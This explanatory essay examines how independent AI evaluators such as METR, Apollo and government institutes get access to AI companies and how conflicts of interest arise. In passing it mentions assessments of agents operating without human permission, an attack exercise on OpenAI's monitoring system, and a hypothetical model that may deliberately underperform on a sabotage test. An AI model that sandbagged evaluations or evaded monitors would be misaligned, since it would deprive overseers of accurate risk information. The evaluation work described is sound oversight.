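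AI companies also give METR free tokens, the units in which they measure and charge for model use. METR uses them for evaluations, other research and engineering. Tokens for testing a particular model are little more than the means of testing it. Tokens for general research are closer to a donation, because they replace money METR would otherwise have to spend. If a company withdrew them, METR's costs would rise on work that has nothing to do with that company. A simple remedy is to buy the tokens at the public price with donors' money, but this isn't possible for an unreleased model, because the company isn't selling it.

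Early access also varies in quality. Google DeepMind let outside groups test its Gemini 1.5 Pro model before release, but only with its safety training in place, and did not let them fine-tune it (train it further). A model that has learned to refuse dangerous requests may look less capable than it is. An evaluator with too little access can report its best guess about the risk, but then a company with bad news does better by withholding it. The evaluator can instead mark the company down for secrecy, but then its ratings no longer reflect what it believes, and the company can publicly say that the evaluator has no idea what is going on inside.

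A company can also limit how much time evaluators have. OpenAI granted extra days for the Hugging Face investigation. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, the investigators, from METR and Redwood Research, received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last of three visits, after they had pointed out gaps in the data. On the original schedule, they would have based their conclusions on incomplete data. The investigators praised the access they eventually got.

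Reuters reported that METR and Redwood edited the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, though they said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed. They also disclosed that the risk of deterring AI companies from bringing in outsiders after serious incidents had influenced their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting. OpenAI did not have to threaten anyone, because the investigators were trying to protect a practice they consider valuable for the whole industry. A rule about fees would not remove that motive.

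### What confidentiality does to an evaluator's silence

METR began as ARC Evals, a team at the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, and took its present name in December 2023, according to METR's *Updates*. Its first well-known work, published in March 2023, was on OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. The team worked under a non-disclosure agreement and was neither entitled nor required to tell anyone outside the companies what it found. OpenAI gave it several early versions of GPT-4 but not the released version, and did not let it fine-tune any of them. Nobody had formally agreed that the findings would affect the decision to release.

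METR later asked people to stop saying it had audited the two models. It described the work as informal pilots or research collaborations and said it had not provided meaningful oversight. Some observers had assumed that METR was monitoring the AI companies and would speak up if it saw something alarming. Under the 2023 terms, they could learn nothing from its silence, because METR would have had no right to speak up.

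Confidentiality also affects what METR's staff say in conversation. Under rules it described in February 2026, METR sorts information into six levels, and its researchers use animal codenames for unreleased models even when everyone in the conversation knows which model they mean. Staff should not comment on AI companies based on non-public information, but they may point out that a company's published safety policy lacks some component. Outside official communications, they should avoid sweeping statements, such as that no company has anything close to a particular ability. METR also warns them against confirming that it lacks access to something, because that reveals information by exclusion.

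These are sensible rules for an organisation that holds several competitors' secrets, and no company would give METR access without something like them. But they require METR researchers to stay quiet about a company even when critics who know less, having read only the public documents, can speculate freely. The last rule also makes it harder to find out which companies have refused METR access, except from its official reports.

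### How METR produced the Frontier Risk Report

By 2026 METR had negotiated much better terms. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI agreed to an assessment of the AI agents they were using internally. METR wanted to know whether such agents could start operating without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers), and supplied non-public information about how it used and monitored AI.

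METR first wrote a private report for each company. Each company then approved which of its non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. METR sent the companies a draft one week before the planned publication date, as notice and not for approval, though it made minor edits for accuracy and added some information in response to comments.

None of the companies had the right to approve the public report, which was an improvement on some of METR's earlier agreements that had required it to submit evaluation reports for approval. A company could not delete a conclusion it disliked, but it could refuse permission to publish the non-public evidence behind that conclusion, or ask METR to anonymize it.

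According to a short summary of the redactions at the top of the report, the companies removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where the text notes otherwise. METR decided what was important and acknowledged that this judgement was subjective. It also acknowledged that the report omitted, without any note in the text, several interesting details supporting its main claims. Readers could therefore tell that METR considered the unmarked omissions unimportant, but not how much was missing.

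Each company could also leave for any reason until it approved the use of its non-public information, and METR would not announce the exit. Readers know that the four named companies stayed, but not whether a fifth started and then left. If assessments like this became routine, unannounced exits could distort the public record. Suppose, with invented numbers, that companies enter 50 assessments, that 10 of these uncover a serious problem, and that companies withdraw from 5 of those 10 before publication. The public would see 45 assessments, 5 of them with a serious problem, and would estimate the rate at 11% instead of 20%. METR could prevent this by naming the participants at the start, although some companies might then decline to take part.

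METR said it had accepted such terms because its work depends on strong working relationships with AI companies. It said this dependence had affected the design of the exercise, including the silent exit, as well as smaller decisions. It set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions, and it sometimes left out unflattering claims because they were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety. METR still stands by its conclusions.

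This is unusually direct evidence that dependence on access can change what an evaluator publishes. METR's admission is credible because it had no obvious reason to exaggerate the problem. The effect may still have been small, since a careful independent evaluator might also drop a claim it could not defend. But a report would be biased if only the claims unflattering to the company had to pass that test. The missing comparisons are probably the bigger loss. An evaluator with inside access to four competitors is one of the few organisations that could identify the most careless of them, which customers and legislators would want to know.

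### Anthropic's embedded evaluators

In an essay of 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei proposed bringing evaluators inside AI companies and letting them publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI said days later that its assessors should have "editorial independence". But two people familiar with the private negotiations told Reuters that as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were both still seeking strict editorial control over what the evaluators could publish. By 8 October, Anthropic had apparently become more flexible with some evaluators.

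Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said that evaluators with whom it had a prior working relationship controlled their own methods, criteria, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

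The companies said they worried that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. One measure under discussion was to have company employees observe the embedded teams as they worked. Another would stop evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. This would protect secrets but make it harder for evaluators to compare companies, and if the rule covered whole organisations, each evaluation organisation would depend on a single company. Rumman Chowdhury, who heads the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", whether or not anyone says so.

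Anthropic announced its terms on 15 October. It is building three tiers of access, which Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* described:

| Tier | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| First (SecureBio) | Narrow investigations | Anthropic must approve |
| Second | More information | No approval; the evaluator may publicly challenge redactions |
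| Third (METR) | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second tier |

Anthropic gave six METR employees hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equivalent to that of its own risk assessment teams. It also encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. The six cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Excluding architecture could matter for safety, because a model's design may affect whether humans can read its reasoning.

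Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or practices. It can require redactions within narrowly defined categories, and METR can publicly dispute these without revealing what they cover. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* gives customer data, privileged information and certain architectural details as examples. These largely match what METR's team is not supposed to see, so Anthropic should rarely need to redact anything if it keeps to such a list.

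The criteria for choosing evaluators are less detailed. According to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*, evaluators must be competent and independent of the company, for example by not holding its shares or receiving its funding. METR meets this test if free tokens don't count as funding. Accenture, which Anthropic pays directly for its work, seems to fail it, unless Anthropic distinguishes between funding an organisation and paying it for a job. The examples of shares and funding don't cover an evaluator's dependence on the company for access, and Anthropic still picks the evaluators.

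The tiers create a further incentive. SecureBio, which has published a pilot review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, is now reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August report. Anthropic told Reuters that after this review it would consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights. A trial period makes sense for an organisation that will handle dangerous information, but SecureBio has to write its review knowing that Anthropic will read it before deciding whether to move SecureBio up a tier. Anthropic could weaken this incentive by publishing the conditions for moving up in advance and limiting them to competence and the handling of secrets.

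Anthropic compared its arrangement with METR to banking supervision, in which regulators station permanent examiners inside the largest banks. METR's access is comparable to the examiners', but its authority is not, because a bank cannot remove its examiners and nothing in the reported terms stops Anthropic from ending the arrangement. The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, which had more than 200 signatories by mid-October, calls for protection from retaliation as well as access and control over findings.

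### Company staff as sources, and the dismissals at OpenAI

Even an evaluator working inside the company needs employees to tell it where to look. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that interviews with employees help outside researchers find their blind spots. A company can therefore limit an evaluation by making its staff reluctant to talk, even if it withholds no documents.

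Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. CNBC reported that Balesni and Korbak believed they were dismissed for how they communicated with third-party evaluators. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (The Indian Express, 2026) reproduced a post in which he wrote that talking to METR was his job, and that OpenAI had told him verbally that the reason was how he communicated with METR, but had given him no details and nothing in writing.

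Balesni gave a similar account in KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). He recalled OpenAI telling him in his exit call that it no longer trusted him because he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies.

OpenAI named contact with evaluators as the offence. Both men think this was a pretext for getting rid of internal critics. Korbak believes OpenAI dismissed him because he had warned for several months that it was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

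OpenAI denies that it fired anyone for raising safety concerns. Its research leaders said in a statement, quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, that a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information. They said the breach of trust went beyond what the three fired researchers had described in their open letter, and that many OpenAI researchers already worked productively with outside safety organisations. The Wall Street Journal, as quoted in Zvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, reported that the three had allegedly shared confidential information with a third-party safety organisation. OpenAI said the misconduct went further than that, but declined to discuss individual cases in detail.

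Outsiders cannot settle this without knowing what the researchers shared, which OpenAI has not disclosed. A company has to be able to dismiss someone who leaks real secrets, even to a well-meaning nonprofit. But the effect on other employees doesn't depend much on who is right, because staff who don't know what they may share are safest telling evaluators as little as possible. According to CNBC, Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones for messages to third parties.

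Korbak also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR. That has not happened so far. On 22 October METR published the results of a three-week exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood attacked OpenAI's internal monitoring system and found new vulnerabilities. On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors, including METR.

The November agreements restrict conversation. According to NPR, if an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo Research's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion. Von Arx said that only two of the four assessors seemed to have permission to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, and that it expects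 to deepen the relationships over time.

Apollo may not publish what it learns from a conversation with an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Under the terms Zvi quotes, if OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule protects readers from rumours, but it also means Apollo has to bring an employee's remark to OpenAI, which may be able to guess who made it. METR had asked companies to allow private interviews with staff in its principles of 14 October. OpenAI may also ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, though not simply because a finding is unfavourable.

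### Whether deeper access costs distance

People who worry about embedded evaluators often assume that closer access brings better evidence but gradually leads the evaluator to see things as the company does. METR's work at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October 2026 allows a partial test of this assumption. METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic gave METR free tokens but did not pay it.

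The access improved the evidence. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. On Anthropic's index of benchmark scores, METR estimated an acceleration of 1.9 times. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 had put it at 1.7, and METR's figure was higher because it included unreleased models. Zvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that an outsider with only the public models could still have argued that progress had jumped once and otherwise kept its old pace. He adds that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so the internal evidence seems to have changed their minds.

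The METR team shows little sign of having adopted Anthropic's view. Anthropic employees estimated in informal polls that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast, but METR treated these estimates as very weak evidence. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on the same access, agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher, went further, writing in a public post that the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" seemed to have been passed.

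METR had been blunt before, when it reviewed the same section of Anthropic's February report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used its models, and METR objected to the survey's sample size, coarse questions and framing. METR also thought the argument missed the possibility of a substantial acceleration, which METR measured six months later. It kept the verdict in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. METR would probably not have written this if it cared only about being invited back, and Anthropic did invite it back.

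These examples show only the criticisms METR published, not any it dropped. The headline finding also may not have hurt Anthropic. The company was preparing to go public at the time, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), and some investors would like to hear that its models are improving twice as fast. A finding that threatened to stop a release would be a harder test of METR's independence.

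Anthropic gave METR access but could redact any non-public information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. For example, METR reported that it saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but said that its understanding of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times and that it was not confident in the conclusion. Anthropic redacted the supporting analysis, so readers cannot examine it. According to Infobae, METR itself thinks the public has to rely on METR's judgement more than is ideal.

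Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote "We redacted a lot" in a post that ETV Bharat reproduced, and he accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. He said the information is commercially sensitive and that publishing it could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks METR worries about. The second reason is serious, but it justifies the same redactions as Anthropic's commercial interest, so outsiders cannot tell which reason decided any particular redaction.

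METR's main engagements since 2023 don't fit a simple exchange of distance for access:

| Engagement | What METR could see | What the company controlled |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and Claude, 2023 | For GPT-4, early versions without fine-tuning | All disclosure outside the company |
| *Frontier Risk Report*, early 2026 | Internal models, their reasoning and private information | Release of its non-public evidence; silent exit |
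| Hugging Face incident, summer 2026 | OpenAI's transcripts, over six days | Redaction of non-public information |
| Research speed at Anthropic, August to October 2026 | Results of unreleased models, computing data and interviews | Redaction of any non-public information |
| Embedded team at Anthropic, from October 2026 | Roughly what Anthropic's risk assessors see | Narrow redactions that METR can dispute |

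As its access deepened, METR also became freer to publish its conclusions and to explain what was missing. It could include in its assessment of Anthropic's research speed a table of the important evidence it was and was not able to discuss, which is far more informative than the general statement in the *Frontier Risk Report*. But over the same period, more of the evidence came from inside the companies, where readers could not examine it.

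Heavy redaction makes METR's independence more important because fewer people can catch a mistake. It also lowers the chance of exposure, and in the earlier calculation, an evaluator benefits from leniency when that chance is low. A second evaluator with access to the same unredacted evidence could raise the chance of exposure without publishing Anthropic's secrets.

McCandlish stressed that this assessment is separate from the embedded programme and began well before it. The categories reported for the embedded team, such as customer data and architecture details, do not obviously cover an analysis of what is speeding up research. If METR's embedded team repeats the assessment, Anthropic will have to publish much more of the evidence or stretch the categories. METR will be free to object publicly if Anthropic stretches them.

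## Shares, past employers and friendships of evaluators' staff

Anthropic redacted so much of METR's evidence on research speed that outsiders have to trust the people who saw it. In November 2026 Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, asked Anthropic to explain the redactions. White (2026), replying as Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, declined to give the committee the unredacted report. The committee therefore has to rely on a few METR researchers, and has good reason to ask whether any of them own shares in Anthropic, used to work there or are close to people who still do.

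People keep these ties when they change jobs. A researcher who owns OpenAI shares has the same conflict of interest at a nonprofit, a consulting firm or a government institute. METR refuses AI companies' money, but its staff include former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR, la organización que Anthropic propone* (2026). Beth Barnes, its founder and chief executive, worked at DeepMind and OpenAI.

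Each tie could matter at different points among the six decisions in an evaluation:

| Tie | Decisions it could affect most | Likely direction |
|---|---|---|
| Shares in the company | Judging ambiguous results; what to publish | Lenient |
| Shares in a rival company | Judging ambiguous results; what to publish | Harsh |
| Hope of a job at the company | Which tests to run; judging results; what to publish | Mostly lenient |
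| A past job at the company | Which tests to run; judging results | Lenient from loyalty, harsh from resentment |
| A partner or close friend at the company | Which evaluator to use; what access to grant; judging results | Mostly lenient |
| An office shared with company staff | Which tests to run; judging results | Towards the company's way of seeing the problem |
| Former evaluators now employed by the company | How to act on the findings; whether to invite the evaluator back | Either |

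### Shares that former staff cannot easily sell

AI companies pay many of their staff partly in shares. Until a company lists on a stock exchange, former staff can usually sell only when the company arranges or permits a sale. Barnes wrote in a footnote to a forum post that she would have sold her OpenAI shares sooner, but chances to sell came only intermittently. OpenAI did not allow her to donate the shares, put them in a fund for later charitable giving or give them to another employee. In September 2021 she made a legally binding pledge to donate 80% of any OpenAI equity she held.

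A rule that evaluators must sell their shares before they assess a company may therefore be impossible to follow. The evaluator can only stay out of the work until her next chance to sell. She also has a second reason to stay on good terms with the company, because it may decide who can sell and when.

Pledging shares to charity partly reduces the conflict of interest. Suppose, with invented figures, that a staff member holds $1 million of shares in the developer and that a finding that delayed a release would lower their value by 2%. She would lose $20,000. If she had pledged 80% of the shares to charity, she would lose $4,000 and the charities would lose $16,000. But she presumably cares about the charities she chose, so she would still have some reason to want the price to rise.

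Anthropic raised money in May 2026 at a valuation of $965 billion, according to Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted*. Even a tiny holding can therefore be a large personal stake, since one millionth of the company would be worth $965,000. Most findings would hardly change the value of a company this large. The exceptions are findings serious enough to stop a release, which are also the ones where the public most needs an impartial evaluator.

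Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) bars evaluators from holding equity in the company they evaluate, but not in its competitors. An evaluator with OpenAI shares could therefore assess Anthropic and gain if a harsh report sent customers to OpenAI. It is also unclear whether the ban applies to each person on the evaluator's team or only to the organisation. If it applies only to the organisation, METR could comply even if one of its researchers owned many shares in the company under evaluation.

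### Past jobs and future ones

The prospect of a job can easily outweigh a shareholding. Suppose a post at the AI company would pay an evaluator $400,000 a year more than she earns now, and a harsh report would lower her chance of getting it by five percentage points. Over three years, the report would cost her an expected $60,000, fifteen times her personal loss in the pledged-shares example. A ban on shares would not remove this incentive, and she may not have told anyone she wants the job.

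If a cooling-off period made the evaluator wait a year before joining the company, she could count on only two of the three years, and the expected cost of a harsh report would fall to $40,000. A longer wait would reduce that cost further, but it would also make evaluation a less attractive career for people who may later want to work for an AI company. Evaluation organizations already struggle to match the companies' pay.

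The hope of a job at an AI company can also encourage evaluators to look for flaws, because a company that wants good safety researchers may notice an evaluator who finds one its own staff missed. This incentive is strongest for clear technical discoveries. An evaluator who takes the harsher view of an ambiguous result is less likely to impress the company, because its staff may think she is wrong.

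A former employee who helped build a company's monitoring system and later evaluates it is partly judging her own work. She may also share her former team's assumptions about which dangers are realistic, and so never propose tests for the others. But she knows which records the company keeps, which measurements its staff distrust and what a complete answer to a question would look like. When an AI company supplies most of the evidence, this knowledge helps her notice what is missing. It is therefore sensible for her to help plan the assessment and for someone else to judge the parts she worked on.

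### Friends, partners and shared offices

METR acknowledged in a report that some of its staff "have strong social ties to employees of AI companies" (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). It added that it was working out of Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some AI company staff. Readers can't tell from this disclosure how many people have such ties, to which companies, or whether those people worked on the assessment.

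Friendship can affect a finding without anyone asking for a favour. Suppose a model fails a sabotage task, and the evaluator cannot tell whether it lacked the skill or held back. A friend at the company tells her that the model often fails such tasks for technical reasons. The friend may well be right, but the evaluator is more likely to accept this explanation from a friend than from a stranger, and may then skip the extra week of tests that would have settled the question. She would also find it unpleasant to publish a report that embarrasses her friends.

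Social ties can also matter before an evaluation starts. A company is more willing to show its secrets to people its staff already know and trust, so well-connected evaluators get invited and given access. The same ties have some benefits for the public, because a worried employee may tell a friend where to look long before she would approach an outside body.

Embedding evaluators in a company creates new ties to its staff. The six METR employees at Anthropic work alongside the staff whose risk assessments they examine. After a year, an evaluator who arrived knowing nobody may have as many friends at Anthropic as a former employee does. Rotating the six would limit these ties, but each newcomer would need time to learn how Anthropic works.

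The team is also unusually isolated from the rest of METR. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects have no access to the embedded team's work. This protects Anthropic's secrets, but it removes an ordinary safeguard against bias, because a METR colleague with no friends at Anthropic cannot check the evidence to see whether the team was too generous. To keep that safeguard, METR would have to put a sceptical colleague without such friendships on the team from the start.

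### The dispute over METR and Anthropic

In an essay of 12 September 2026, Amodei proposed evaluators "such as" METR, and critics soon examined METR's ties to Anthropic. A post on X by the writer Kevin Bass drew nearly 5 million views. His main allegation was about Anthropic shares held by METR's donors, not its staff, and Protos had not verified it.

The New York Post followed on 15 September with *Meet Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s handpicked super-woke globalists* (Barrabi, 2026). Barrabi traced METR's roots to key figures in effective altruism, a movement that tries to use reason and money to do the most good, and noted that its supporters once included Sam Bankman-Fried, an early investor in Anthropic who later went to prison for fraud. Barrabi disputed METR's claim to be fully independent on these grounds.

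Unlike the political labels in the article, the shared movement has some bearing on whether METR's findings are sound, because people in the same movement are more likely to be friends and tend to share assumptions. But an evaluator who shares effective altruists' worries about AI catastrophe would, if anything, be inclined to overstate the danger. To show that METR is lenient with Anthropic, a critic would need evidence of ties between the particular people who write METR's reviews and the people whose work they review.

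In the same dispute, a commenter cited by Protos pointed out that Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario Amodei's sister, is married to Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving. Anthropic has also hired Karnofsky to work on its AI safety strategy (Mathews and Goldman, 2025, *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei’s husband*, Fortune). The marriage links Anthropic to a funder but does not involve anyone at METR. Karnofsky's job is more relevant to METR's independence, because a METR reviewer who was close to anyone working on Anthropic's safety strategy would have a conflict when reviewing that strategy.

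Gyges made the more careful case against METR, drawing partly on METR's own disclosures. Gyges argued that METR could not be a meaningful check on Anthropic because it was not independent enough, had too few staff, and Anthropic could revoke any authority it had. On independence, Gyges noted that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people she was auditing would generally count as conflicted, and thought that METR would probably have to withdraw altogether under such standards. Gyges praised METR's candour about its social ties but thought it had understated the problem.

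In its published position, METR describes accurate and impartial assessment as its highest priority. It refuses donations from AI companies' employees, so a researcher's friend at Anthropic cannot also donate to METR. This refusal does not address the friendship itself, and for such conflicts METR relies on reducing them where it can and disclosing the rest.

METR's reviews are better evidence of its independence than its promises are, but that evidence is mixed. When it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was "very low but not negligible", but considered several of the supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments. It said it would have been less confident in its conclusion if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. A critic could see favoritism in METR's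 faulting the reasoning but approving the conclusion, though weeks of safe public use are legitimate evidence and METR disclosed how much it relied on them. METR had been harsher a month earlier, when it rejected Anthropic's argument about automated research.

METR's later finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed does little to settle the dispute. METR attributed most of the acceleration, with substantial uncertainty, to the use of AI in research. White wrote in the letter to Byrne's committee that Anthropic broadly agreed with the report's conclusions, and an evaluator needs little independence to publish something the company accepts. A more direct test would be to give the same unredacted evidence to two reviewers, one with friends at the company and one without, and compare what they write before they speak to each other.

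### Financial auditors' rules and METR's policy

Gyges's comparison with accountants is useful because financial auditors have had to write down which ties disqualify them. For auditors of companies listed in the United States, the main rules come from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the markets regulator. In simplified form, they would translate to AI evaluation like this:

| Tie | Rule for financial auditors | Equivalent for an AI evaluator |
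|---|---|---|
| Shares | People on the audit, those who supervise them, and their spouses and dependants may hold none in the client | A chief executive with OpenAI shares could not supervise an assessment of OpenAI |
| Family | A spouse, parent, child or sibling may not hold an accounting or financial oversight role at the client | An evaluator could not assess a risk report that her brother helped to write |
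| Past job | Former client staff may not help to audit any period in which they worked there | A former Anthropic researcher could assess only work done after she left |
| Next job | A member of the audit team must generally wait a year before taking a financial oversight role at the client | An evaluator could not go straight from assessing a company to running its safety team |

Breaking one of these rules can make the whole audit firm lose its independence from that client, so the firm has a strong reason to check its staff's ties before work begins. The ban on shares has no exception for small holdings or for shares promised to charity. If METR had been an audit firm, Barnes could not have supervised work on OpenAI until she had disposed of her shares, regardless of any pledge to donate them.

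None of these specific rules mentions friendship. The SEC relies on a general test of whether a reasonable investor who knew all the facts would think the auditor capable of impartial judgement. It applied this test to private relationships in two cases that Ernst & Young paid $9.3 million to settle in 2016. One involved an audit partner's romantic relationship with a client's chief accounting officer, and the other a partner's overly close friendship with a client's finance chief. Gyges is therefore right about how auditors treat such ties. But the rules apply mainly to the people on the audit and their superiors, so a firm can often solve the problem by assigning someone else. Whether METR would have to withdraw altogether depends on who has the ties, which its general disclosure does not specify.

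In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues recommend a lighter rule, under which lead auditors hold no shares in the company they audit and other team members disclose theirs. This keeps scarce specialists available while restricting the people with the most say over the final report. But lead auditors see only what their team brings them. If a specialist with shares decides that a model's odd behaviour was a technical fault, the lead auditor may never hear about it. Apollo Research's rule is stricter, since it recuses anyone with a financial interest.

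METR commits to mitigating conflicts "where possible" and disclosing the rest. Mitigation could mean selling shares, recusal or adding a second reviewer. The main difference from the auditors' rules is that METR can proceed with a remaining conflict and tell its readers, whereas an audit firm with a prohibited tie cannot do the audit.

Readers can't tell a trivial case from a serious one if a disclosure says only that "some staff" have social ties. METR could be much more specific and still protect people's privacy. For example, it could report that two of six reviewers had close friends on the team that wrote the risk report, and that neither reviewer had judged the section on monitoring.

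### What a strict rule would do to a small team

The usual objection to stricter rules is that few people can evaluate advanced AI models, and nearly all of them have worked with the AI companies or know people there. This objection has some merit for a small organisation like METR, which lists 25 technical staff on its website.

Suppose that 12 of an evaluator's 25 technical staff have the skills for a particular assessment, which needs six people for four weeks. The ties in this example are invented, and each rule applies on top of those above it:

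| Rule | Qualified staff it removes | Qualified staff left |
|---|---|---|
| No shares in the company | 2 | 10 |
| No job there in the past two years | 2 | 8 |
| No partner or close relative there | 1 | 7 |
| No close friends there | 4 | 3 |
| No such tie to any rival AI company | 2 | 1 |

The first three rules resemble those for financial auditors, and the evaluator can follow them and still have one more person than it needs. The ban on friendships leaves it with three people, half the team it needs. They would take eight weeks to do the work, and if the company allowed only four weeks, they would have to drop about half the tests. The evaluator could fill the gaps with less skilled staff, or it could turn the job down, in which case the company might hire a competitor with looser rules.

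A ban on friendships would also be hard to enforce. Shareholdings and past jobs can be checked against records, but only the evaluator and her friends know how close they are. Researchers could keep the work by hiding a friendship, so the ban would exclude only those who disclosed one. It might also select the evaluators who knew the company least well.

Still, a shortage of experts does not justify every exception. Even in this small team, the rules on shares, recent jobs and family excluded five people and left enough to do the work. The shortage should also ease as the field grows and evaluators train people from computer security, accounting and other professions, who have fewer friends at AI companies. If an evaluator recruits only through its existing network, every qualified candidate it finds will continue to have ties to those companies.

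Friendships call for a narrower recusal. In the example, the four people with friends at the company could build and run the tests, while the three without ties judged ambiguous results and decided what to publish. All seven could then contribute, which is enough people for the job. The three would still depend on their colleagues' choice of tests, so they should approve the tests before anyone runs them and be able to order more.

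## When a government runs or funds the evaluator

A government can pay for evaluations out of taxes, so its evaluators do not need fees from AI companies. It also has rules about the personal interests of its staff. US law, for example, generally makes it a crime for federal employees to work on a matter in which they have a financial interest. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* gives the "absence of conflicts of interest" as one reason third-party evaluations often have legitimacy, whether a government or someone else conducts them.

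But a government also wants investment, jobs and an advantage over rival countries, and AI companies can help with all of these. Its influence over an evaluator depends on the relationship between them. UK AISI and CAISI are part of their governments, so ministers and senior officials can give them orders. METR takes some public money but hires its own staff and publishes under its own name. A government can influence METR mainly by deciding which work to fund and whether to renew the funding.

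### Two institutes without a statute

No statute defines the tasks of UK AISI or CAISI. The executive branch of each government created its institute in November 2023 and can reshape it without asking the legislature.

| | UK AISI | CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | No statute of its own | No statute of its own; several bills would provide one |
| Parent department | Science, Innovation and Technology | Commerce, through NIST |
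| Yearly budget | Roughly $80–90 million | $10 million, plus about $5 million from a temporary loan |
| Staff | More than three times as many as CAISI | Small, but with a strong technical reputation |
| Agreements with AI companies | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Publication | Publishes its own reports, with no legal duty to do so | Officials ordered a halt in June 2026 |
| New name in 2025 | AI Security Institute, from 14 February | Center for AI Standards and Innovation, from 3 June |

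The UK budget is an estimate from two comparisons. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) put CAISI's $10 million at about one-eighth of the UK figure, which implies $80 million. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* included the loan and put UK funding at almost six times CAISI's $15 million, or a little under $90 million. (Transformer's main funder is the philanthropy Coefficient Giving.)

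In 2025, the UK and US governments both dropped the word "safety" from the names of their AI institutes and changed the institutes' work. The UK government said its institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as cyberattacks and crime, and not on bias or freedom of speech. In the United States, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards", as quoted in Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*.

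CAISI's tasks now combine evaluation with promotion. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, CAISI evaluates risks such as hacking and biological and chemical weapons. It is also the industry's main point of contact in government, works to ensure American dominance of international standards, and guards against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". An official who finds a serious flaw in an American model could therefore give foreign regulators an argument that her own organisation has to oppose.

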